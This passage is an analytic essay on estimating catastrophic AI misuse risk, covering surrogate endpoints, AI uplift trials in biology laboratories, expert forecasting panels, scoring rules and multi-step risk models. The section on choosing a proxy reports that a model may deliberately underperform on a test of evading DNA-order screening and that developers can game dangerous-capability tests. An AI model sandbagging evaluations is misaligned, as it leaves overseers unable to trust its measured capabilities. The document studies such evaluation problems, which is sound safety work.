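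Catastrophic misuse may be too rare to appear in a simulation. Suppose a service has 100 million users with 100 conversations each, and ten of those users are planning a mass killing. One in 10 million conversations would be theirs, so a simulation of a million conversations would probably include none of them. If it did include one, the grader would judge a single reply without knowing what else the person had learned or was able to do.

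The developer could include a larger share of dangerous conversations and correct for this afterwards, as Williams and colleagues propose. The correction requires knowing how common such conversations are, and old conversations don't predict this well, because a more capable model may attract people who had no use for the old one.

Capability and safeguard tests can still inform a decision about catastrophic misuse. If a model can't perform a necessary step even with its safeguards off, that is a reason to release it, and if an expert gets past the safeguards in ten minutes, that is a reason to wait. But comparing release with restriction requires an estimate of how much risk release adds each year, and neither result provides one. In the invented example of a $1 trillion cyberattack, the choice depended on whether release added more than 0.12 percentage points of risk a year, which no test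 described here can measure.

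## Substitute measures of harm and how to test them

A developer that cannot measure a harm directly can measure a proxy, which is something it expects to rise and fall with the harm. Doctors have relied on proxies, usually called surrogate endpoints, for decades because a trial that counts deaths can take years, while blood pressure responds to a drug within weeks. They have also seen a proxy fail badly even though there were good reasons to trust it.

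### The drugs that improved the proxy

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which a chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that doctors wanted to stop these beats because they reduce the blood that the heart pumps and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is quickly fatal. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected these drugs to save lives.

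The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that expectation in the late 1980s. Its investigators enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and still had at least six extra beats an hour. They randomly assigned only those whose extra beats had already subsided on one of the drugs, so the proxy had improved for everyone in the comparison. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as Journal Watch (1991) reported. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

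A doctor who treated only the 755 patients given the drugs would have seen fewer extra heartbeats and 92% of the patients alive after ten months. Without the placebo group, people would have had little reason to suspect the drugs.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom they had no direct data. Evidence that a proxy predicts an outcome in one group of people may not hold in another, and the same is true of evidence that it doesn't.

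### What a proxy has to satisfy

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a proxy needs before it can replace the real outcome in a trial. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns his criteria into four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the real outcome.
2. The treatment affects the proxy.
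3. The proxy and the real outcome are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the proxy, the treatment has no remaining effect on the real outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. If Z is the treatment, S the proxy and T the real outcome, it requires

*P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)*

In other words, once we know a patient's proxy value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the proxy. The heart drugs reduced extra beats but raised deaths, so they must have also affected survival in some other way.

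*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Meeting it can also mean little in a small study, because analysts often accept the fourth condition when the remaining effect is not statistically significant, and with few patients even a large effect may not reach significance.

For AI misuse, the treatment is access to a model and the outcome might be deaths from a biological attack. Nobody can run that trial, so the first and fourth conditions can't be checked. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes another requirement, causal necessity, under which a treatment can affect the outcome only if it has affected the proxy. A proxy that meets only this requirement can be used to rule out added risk but not to establish it. For example, suppose a model can add to the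 risk only by getting attackers further in the laboratory. A model that gives no help there adds no risk, but one that does help may still add none, because the attackers may fail at a later step.

### Test scores and written plans

The proxies for a biological attack form a chain that runs from doing well on test questions to writing a workable plan, succeeding in the laboratory, carrying out an attack and killing people. Researchers have studied the first three links by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already have.

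The gains on test questions are large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading models of 2025 and others with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group.

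On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. In molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%.

Models gave novices no gain on one benchmark, a long virology design task that was closer to planning an experiment than to answering a question. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. The researchers gave everyone the published paper that described the method, which may have removed most of the models' advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence about whether models help with planning in general.

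Anthropic tested planning more directly before it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic biological scenarios using a version of the model without safeguards. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model working alone with software tools, but experts consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. Anthropic also reported improved performance in a separate trial on writing a laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virus.

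Every plan had a critical flaw, which suggests that the graduates would be unlikely to carry one out successfully. This is weaker evidence about uplift, because the result would be the same if the model had reduced the number of critical flaws in a plan from ten to one. Comparing the graduates with experts does not isolate the model's contribution either, since experts would probably write better plans even without the model.

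Earlier planning trials found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. A red-team exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. But the exercise compared only 15 teams, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so it could have missed a substantial effect.

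### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts research organisation Active Site, provides the best evidence on the laboratory link. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

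Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Three core tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing particles of a harmless virus. Participants also had to learn accurate pipetting and measure a quantity of RNA. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The people who graded the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

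The team's preregistered main outcome was the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Outcome | Success rate with models ÷ rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
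| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing virus particles | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Accurate pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

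People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

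#### How much the result rules out

The trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed than did. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

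A likelihood ratio gives a better idea of what the counts show. Nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. That split is 2.4 times as likely if models make no difference as it is if they double the odds of completion. The ratio is six when the comparison is with tripled odds, and 16 when it is with odds multiplied by 4.16, the figure from the test questions.

The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling but fairly strong evidence that the gain on test questions did not fully carry over to the laboratory. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different people and tasks. Nobody has yet tested the same novices on both sets of tasks.

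#### Where the gain went

When a model increases novices' knowledge, their success in the laboratory may rise by the same proportion or not at all. Suppose that 100 novices attempt a task that requires correct instructions and steady hands. Five of them have steady hands, and a model raises the number with correct instructions from 20 to 80. If instructions and steady hands are unrelated, the expected number of successes also rises fourfold, from one to four. If the five with steady hands are also resourceful people who would have found the instructions anyway, five succeed with or without the model, even though the proxy, the number with correct instructions, rises just as much.

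Some of the trial's data fit the second case. Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully, but those who used models more were not significantly more successful. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

The models' instructions were not always correct either. In the DNA task, models frequently gave wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate as people without models. An expert might have noticed the mistakes. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so they didn't use all the help available.

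### The wrong people and the wrong models

Trained biologists who lack only one speciality may be a greater concern than novices. They already have the manual skills that the novices were missing, so better knowledge could lead directly to laboratory success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to bridge such gaps, and Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may save even experts substantial time. Active Site's result provides little evidence about experts. Two earlier laboratory trials had only eight and ten participants, far too few to settle the matter for either group.

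The models are also out of date. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites later work in which frontier models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA.

Laboratory robots may remove the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a robot. The novices at Active Site could use the same model, but their group did no better at assembling DNA than the other group. The tasks differed and the robot result was a single demonstration, but it suggests that the novices were held back partly by their manual skill and the questions they asked the model. Anyone with access to a suitable robot might avoid those limits.

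Evidence on newer models is limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, another company's model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Graders looked for 14 elements that a working protocol would need. Plans written with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

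Both objections are sound. Active Site's trial is useful evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but a developer should not cite it to clear a model released in late 2026. However, the objections do not show that test scores measure laboratory success. A newer model's higher score could mean that it now helps novices with laboratory work or merely that it answers more questions correctly, and only another laboratory trial can distinguish the two.

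### Why uplift needs a control group

Active Site's results would have looked much more alarming without a control group. Four beginners with AI models completed the core steps of making a virus, but so did five beginners without AI. More than two-thirds of the group with models learned to grow human cells, compared with more than half of the control group.

Red-team reports rarely include such a comparison, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out. Testers usually stop once the model has produced harmful content. They don't find out whether a user could act on it, or could have found the same thing with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working without the model, the model working alone, and people working with it. Their main measure is

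*uplift = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it*

Comparing users' scores with the model's own score shows whether they are getting everything they could from it. In Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, novices with models scored about half as well as the best model alone. A trial of inexperienced users may therefore underestimate how much the same model could help people who learn to use it better.

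If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. The warning means little in a small trial, because even if none of ten controls succeeds, the true success rate without the model could still be as high as 26%.

Their advice on sample size deserves more caution. They rightly say that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, and they recommend planning each trial around the smallest effect that would matter, but their example of such an effect is fivefold. In the invented cyberattack example, release raised the yearly risk by only two-thirds, from 0.3% to 0.5%, and that was enough to settle the decision. Hong and colleagues planned for a 90% chance of detection. To have the same chance of detecting a two-thirds rise in Active Site's main outcome, from 6.6% to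 11%, a trial would need about 700 people in each group, about nine times as many as they had.

The choice of control group also determines what a trial measures. Active Site compared models with today's internet, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, and Reflection compared its model with a competitor's. As with other estimates of marginal risk, a company deciding whether to restrict its own model should let the control group use competitors' models.

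Large trials take months, and developers may replace a model before its trial ends. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using completed trials to learn how uplift varies with benchmark scores, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores and using human trials only for spot checks. Benchmarks would then be tested proxies for uplift. But estimating this relationship requires results from many models, and there has been only one sizeable trial for laboratory work.

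### Choosing a proxy

A developer can reduce the chance of repeating the heart doctors' mistake by working through four steps before it relies on a proxy:

1. State the causal link. The developer writes down who would cause the harm, which step the proxy measures, and why a change at that step should change the harm. It also lists other routes by which the model could affect the harm. "The model answers virology questions" is not enough. "The model lets a trained chemist grow a virus without a virologist" is a claim that someone can test.

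2. Find a case where someone measured both ends. The best case is a controlled trial that recorded the proxy and the next link for the same people. For cyberattacks, near misses after release may help to fill gaps. If no such case exists, the developer should label the link as an assumption. The same applies to counting the software vulnerabilities a model finds, which is a proxy for the damage attackers could do.

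3. Carry the uncertainty forward. Suppose a company puts the yearly risk from novices without models at 0.1% and has only Active Site's main result to go on. If it assumes that the later steps stay the same, the risk with models could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.26%. Reporting only the central figure, 0.08%, would make the models look protective.

4. Watch for gaming once the proxy becomes a target. A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous ability. It can get one by testing half-heartedly or by training the model to fail that particular test. A model may also deliberately underperform. Mythos Preview did worse than two earlier, less capable Claude models on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. There may be an innocent explanation, but an unexpected drop like this calls for a second test that the developer has not used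 in training. The developer should also keep some questions secret, since some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found test questions posted in full online.

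## Forecasts of rare harm

No test measures the yearly probability of a disaster that has never happened, so people have to estimate it. Researchers who collect these estimates usually start with a question that specifies a harm, its size and a date precisely enough that people could later agree on the answer. Panel members answer separately so that nobody defers to the most confident member. In the Delphi method, they then read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own over several rounds. Finally, the researchers combine the answers, often by taking the median.

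Many panels mix specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Specialists know more about the harm, and superforecasters have more practice at turning what they know into probabilities.

### The 2025 epidemic forecasts

In July 2025 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

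The institute then asked how the risk would change under 13 hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if models matched a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments, and to 1.25% if models enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around the safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Superforecasters gave similar answers about the advances. The protective measures included keeping frontier models' weights closed, so the 0.4% estimate does not apply to a developer planning to publish them.

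Most survey respondents expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a report carried by Wish Pittsburgh. By April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team.

Someone who took the forecasts at face value would therefore have raised their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% that spring. But the respondents had overestimated how hard the test was, and they may also have misjudged what passing it would mean. Someone who expects no model to pass a test until the 2030s probably imagines that any model able to pass it could also do many other things.

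### Checking the forecasters against a trial

Active Site's laboratory trial of novices offered a rare chance to check forecasts about one of the steps that could lead to harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, before the results were known, what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

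| | With the internet only | With models and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At a 27% success rate, about 21 of the 77 novices with models would have finished, but only four did. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups, and the virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest from the actual success rates. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. However, the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The superforecasters' advantage also depends on the measure. They came closest to both success rates, but their medians implied that models would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians implied an increase of only a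 third, which was closer to the actual ratio. Most uplift studies report their results as this ratio.

The forecasters had also estimated the 2028 risk of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, after seeing the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

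That small revision can be defended because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and novices are not the only possible attackers. If novices with models accounted for a third of a forecaster's 0.3% estimate, removing them entirely would still leave 0.2%. But the trial would then provide no evidence about the remaining two-thirds of the estimate.

The estimates also appear inconsistent. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%. Before the real result was known, the median forecasts had been 27% for novices' success with models and 0.3% for outbreak risk. Medians of separate questions need not be consistent, and the imagined trial had a weaker control group. Still, people may react more strongly to a number they are given than to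 the same number when it is their own guess.

The panel disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Suppose a release would multiply the risk by five, as the median expert of 2025 thought the virology result would. It would then add at most 0.02 percentage points a year by the low group's estimates and at least 4 points by the high group's. In the invented cyberattack example, restriction was justified if the release added more than 0.12 points, so a disagreement this wide would not settle whether to restrict. The range narrowed in the second survey, but respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so they may have converged without becoming more accurate.

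The forecasters therefore expected high scores on a virology test too late and success in laboratory work too soon. A developer can use their 0.3% estimate as a starting point, but these results don't show that it is within even a factor of ten of the true value.

### A panel with much higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21% without further measures and 12% with "pragmatic mitigations", which the survey left largely undefined.

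| | 2025 epidemic forecast | 2026 Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation |
| Cause | Any human cause, with or without AI | People using AI |
| Combined by | Median | Mean |
| Chance in one year | 0.3% | About 4.6% |
| Chance in five years | About 1.5% | 21% |

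The conversions between one-year and five-year figures assume the same risk each year. The Delphi figure is about 14 times as high, even though its threshold is a million deaths rather than 100,000.

Much of the gap probably exists because an event can qualify through either deaths or financial damage. A wave of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anybody. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report that estimates the risk from lone attackers, equates 10,000 deaths with $120 billion in damage. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 8,300 deaths, which makes the financial threshold about 120 times lower than the death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

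The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, with catastrophe the highest. Someone who had no idea and divided it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that this avoidance can persist when researchers combine many people's estimates.

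The choice of average also matters. If seven experts say 1% and three say 65%, the mean is about 20% and the median is 1%. The median is safer if the three were careless. But if each of the ten is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability for calculating expected losses, and the median ignores the three high forecasts. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors appear to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare. Averages of such numbers may never converge, however many experts a researcher adds. A developer should therefore ask for the individual answers.

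The choice of panel can make an even larger difference. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament put the risk of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. Only 14 biorisk experts took part in the first survey. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts. The gap may exist because specialists see dangers that generalists miss, or because people who already fear a danger are more likely to specialise in it.

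In the 2025 epidemic study, however, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. This suggests wording and averaging explain more of the gap than the choice of panel, although AI experts may be more pessimistic than biologists. Asking one panel both questions would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of panel.

Combining the Delphi estimates also requires care. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it could be close to the highest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated. They describe their percentages as a summary of expert beliefs, so a developer should not treat them as measured rates in a release calculation.

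### Why scoring rules fail here

Weather forecasters improve because somebody scores them. A common method is the Brier score,

*(p − o)²*

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

*(p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, because honesty is the best strategy.

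For rare harms, reporting an honest estimate still gives the best expected score, but it improves the score very little. Suppose the true yearly risk is 0.3%, and one forecaster reports 0.3% while another reports 1.5%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.012², or 0.000144. If a sponsor paid each forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times their Brier score, the more accurate forecaster would earn an average of 14 cents more.

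Telling the two forecasters apart also takes centuries. Each year without an epidemic favours 0.3% over 1.5% by 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or 1.012 to one, and each year with an epidemic favours 1.5% by five to one. If 0.3% is right, the average gain for the better forecaster, on a logarithmic scale, is

*0.997 × ln(0.997 ÷ 0.985) + 0.003 × ln(0.003 ÷ 0.015) ≈ 0.0072*

To expect a tenfold advantage, the forecasters need ln 10 ÷ 0.0072, or about 320, independent yearly questions. Even then, the result would depend heavily on luck. The lower forecast would lead by 48 to one if no epidemics occurred, by nine or ten to one if one occurred (about the number a 0.3% risk would produce), and by less than two to one if two occurred.

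There is only one such question a year. A sponsor could ask about hundreds of rare harms at once, but many would share causes, and skill at predicting dam failures may not carry over to predicting biological attacks.

Paying forecasters creates another problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who forecasts whether the firm will go bankrupt and gets paid only if it survives. The employee has an incentive to report a risk of zero, because a higher forecast would earn a larger reward only if the firm went bankrupt and could not pay it. A prize for predicting a global catastrophe has the same flaw.

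### Questions that resolve sooner

One partial remedy is to score forecasters on related questions that resolve within a few years, then give more weight to those who were accurate. The best test so far is the 2022 tournament, in which 169 participants answered 172 questions. Outcomes were known for 38 of those questions when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

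Accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views of long-term risk. Even a strong correlation would have shown only which view the better short-term forecasters held, not that the view was right. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to use a panel.

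The forecasts of AI progress were far off. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave it 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Superforecasters therefore did worse than experts on the speed of AI progress but apparently better on the laboratory trial, so these data don't give developers one group to trust on every question.

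Short-term questions are more useful for catching an outdated assumption. If a forecast of low risk depends on models failing a virology test until 2030, its author should record that assumption. If a model then passes the test in 2025, the forecast needs to be redone.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. They divide forecasters with strong records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and the closest predictions win the largest prizes. If the other group is careful and skilled, a forecaster's best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

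But a group can also earn prizes without thinking. If everybody predicts that pandemics will kill no one in the next century, everybody's forecasts match, and nobody gains by doing serious work and giving a different answer. Karger and colleagues expect this strategy to fail when participants know that at least some of the others will work hard. They also recommend keeping the teams anonymous so that friends cannot agree on an answer.

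In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten things that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.52 with reciprocal scoring, −0.53 with Brier scoring and −0.34 for people with no reward for accuracy. The two scored groups were statistically indistinguishable on that measure, but reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates.

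Lehmann points out that the participants predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, not a group of their peers. They may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, so the result is weaker evidence for having two ordinary groups predict each other. Lehmann also describes a study of low-probability events, which is closer to the problem developers face. In that study, scoring people against a combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did.

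The method still cannot correct an error that both groups share. It also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. An employee of an AI company who has seen an alarming unpublished test would do best to forecast as if the test did not exist, since the other group has not heard of it. Karger and colleagues suggest using teams large enough that private knowledge becomes unlikely, but even a large team may not know a company's secrets.

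The 2022 tournament also measured how well people predicted others' forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. The pattern could also arise if people assume that others think roughly as they do, because those with ordinary views would then predict the group better than those with extreme views, regardless of who is right about extinction.

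### Breaking the risk into steps

A person asked for the chance of a catastrophe has to combine many judgements in one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research organisation SaferAI, separate them. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that together represent the main ways the harm could happen.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the stages of an attack and the damage from a success.
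3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurements, such as benchmark scores, that could indicate how much a model helps.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given score.
6. Combine the estimates.

The central formula is

*yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of passing every stage × damage per success*

Here is an invented chain for attacks on company networks:

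| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading unnoticed | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of then disabling the backups | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks each year | 1 | 2.7 |
| Damage per success | $200 million | $200 million |
| Yearly harm | $200 million | $540 million |

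The harm nearly triples even though no quantity in the chain rises by more than half. A panel that guessed the total directly could easily miss this. The chain also highlights the backups, where the model gives no help. If a later model raised that 10% to 30%, the harm would triple again.

Multiplication also compounds errors. Six of the numbers in each column are estimates. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 64 when all the errors point the same way, and by a factor of about five when they are independent. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for ranges and run Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value from each range, multiply the values, and repeat this many times to get a range for the result. If the experts' ranges are too narrow, the final range will be too.

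Experts also have to estimate the success rate at each stage among attackers who have passed the earlier ones. Suppose one attacker in ten can get into a network and one in ten can disable the backups. If the two skills are unrelated, one in 100 can do both. But if the same people have both skills, one in ten can do both, and multiplying the two rates would understate the risk tenfold.

The method's best feature is that researchers can check each step separately. If a model of biological risk had used the median forecast of 27% for novices' laboratory success, replacing it with the trial's result of 5.2% would have cut the model's risk estimate about fivefold. The trial's result applies only to a harmless virus and the AI models of mid-2025, but the forecast was a guess about the same conditions.

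*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a chain of this sort. It concludes that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and did well in a study of attack planning, the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but they had seen its reasoning, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. All the forecasts were highly uncertain.

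SaferAI has applied its method most fully to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine risk models built with it, using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts. Murray and colleagues say the models are hard to validate because data on harm caused by AI is scarce. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that similar methods work well for reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails. A general-purpose AI system can be used in ways nobody has listed, and the total risk estimate omits any attack the modelers did not imagine.

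### Risk given release and risk from release

An accurate forecast of how likely a disaster is, given that the company releases the model, can still mislead a developer who reads it as an estimate of what release would do. The company's decision to release is also evidence about the model, and a forecaster should take that evidence into account.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company's own tests, which outsiders can't see, usually reveal whether it is:

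| | Yearly risk if released | Yearly risk if withheld | Chance that the company releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Acceptable model | 0.2% | 0.1% | 95% |

Release doubles the risk for both acceptable and dangerous models. Yet an outside forecaster who knows all these numbers should put the risk at 0.25% given release and 0.84% given withholding, because a released model is almost certainly acceptable and a withheld one is probably dangerous. Anyone who subtracted one forecast from the other to estimate the effect of release would wrongly conclude that release reduces the risk.

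The risk would be 0.56% if the company were forced to release the model regardless of its test results, and 0.28% if it were forced to withhold it, so release adds 0.28 percentage points. Comparing forecasts conditional on the company's own choice can also overstate the risk that release adds. If a company releases mainly when its rivals do, forecasters will associate its releases with years when many dangerous models are available, and the difference between the two forecasts will be larger than the effect of its own release.

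Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of mask mandates. A forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths in a country with a mandate, even while believing that masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. They propose asking instead what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else as it is now. For a model, forecasters could be asked how likely the harm would be within a year if a coin toss today decided that the company must release the model, and how likely it would be if the coin toss decided that the company must withhold it. The coin toss matters because forecasters can't infer anything about the model from its result. They should still count what follows from each decision, such as a rival's response.

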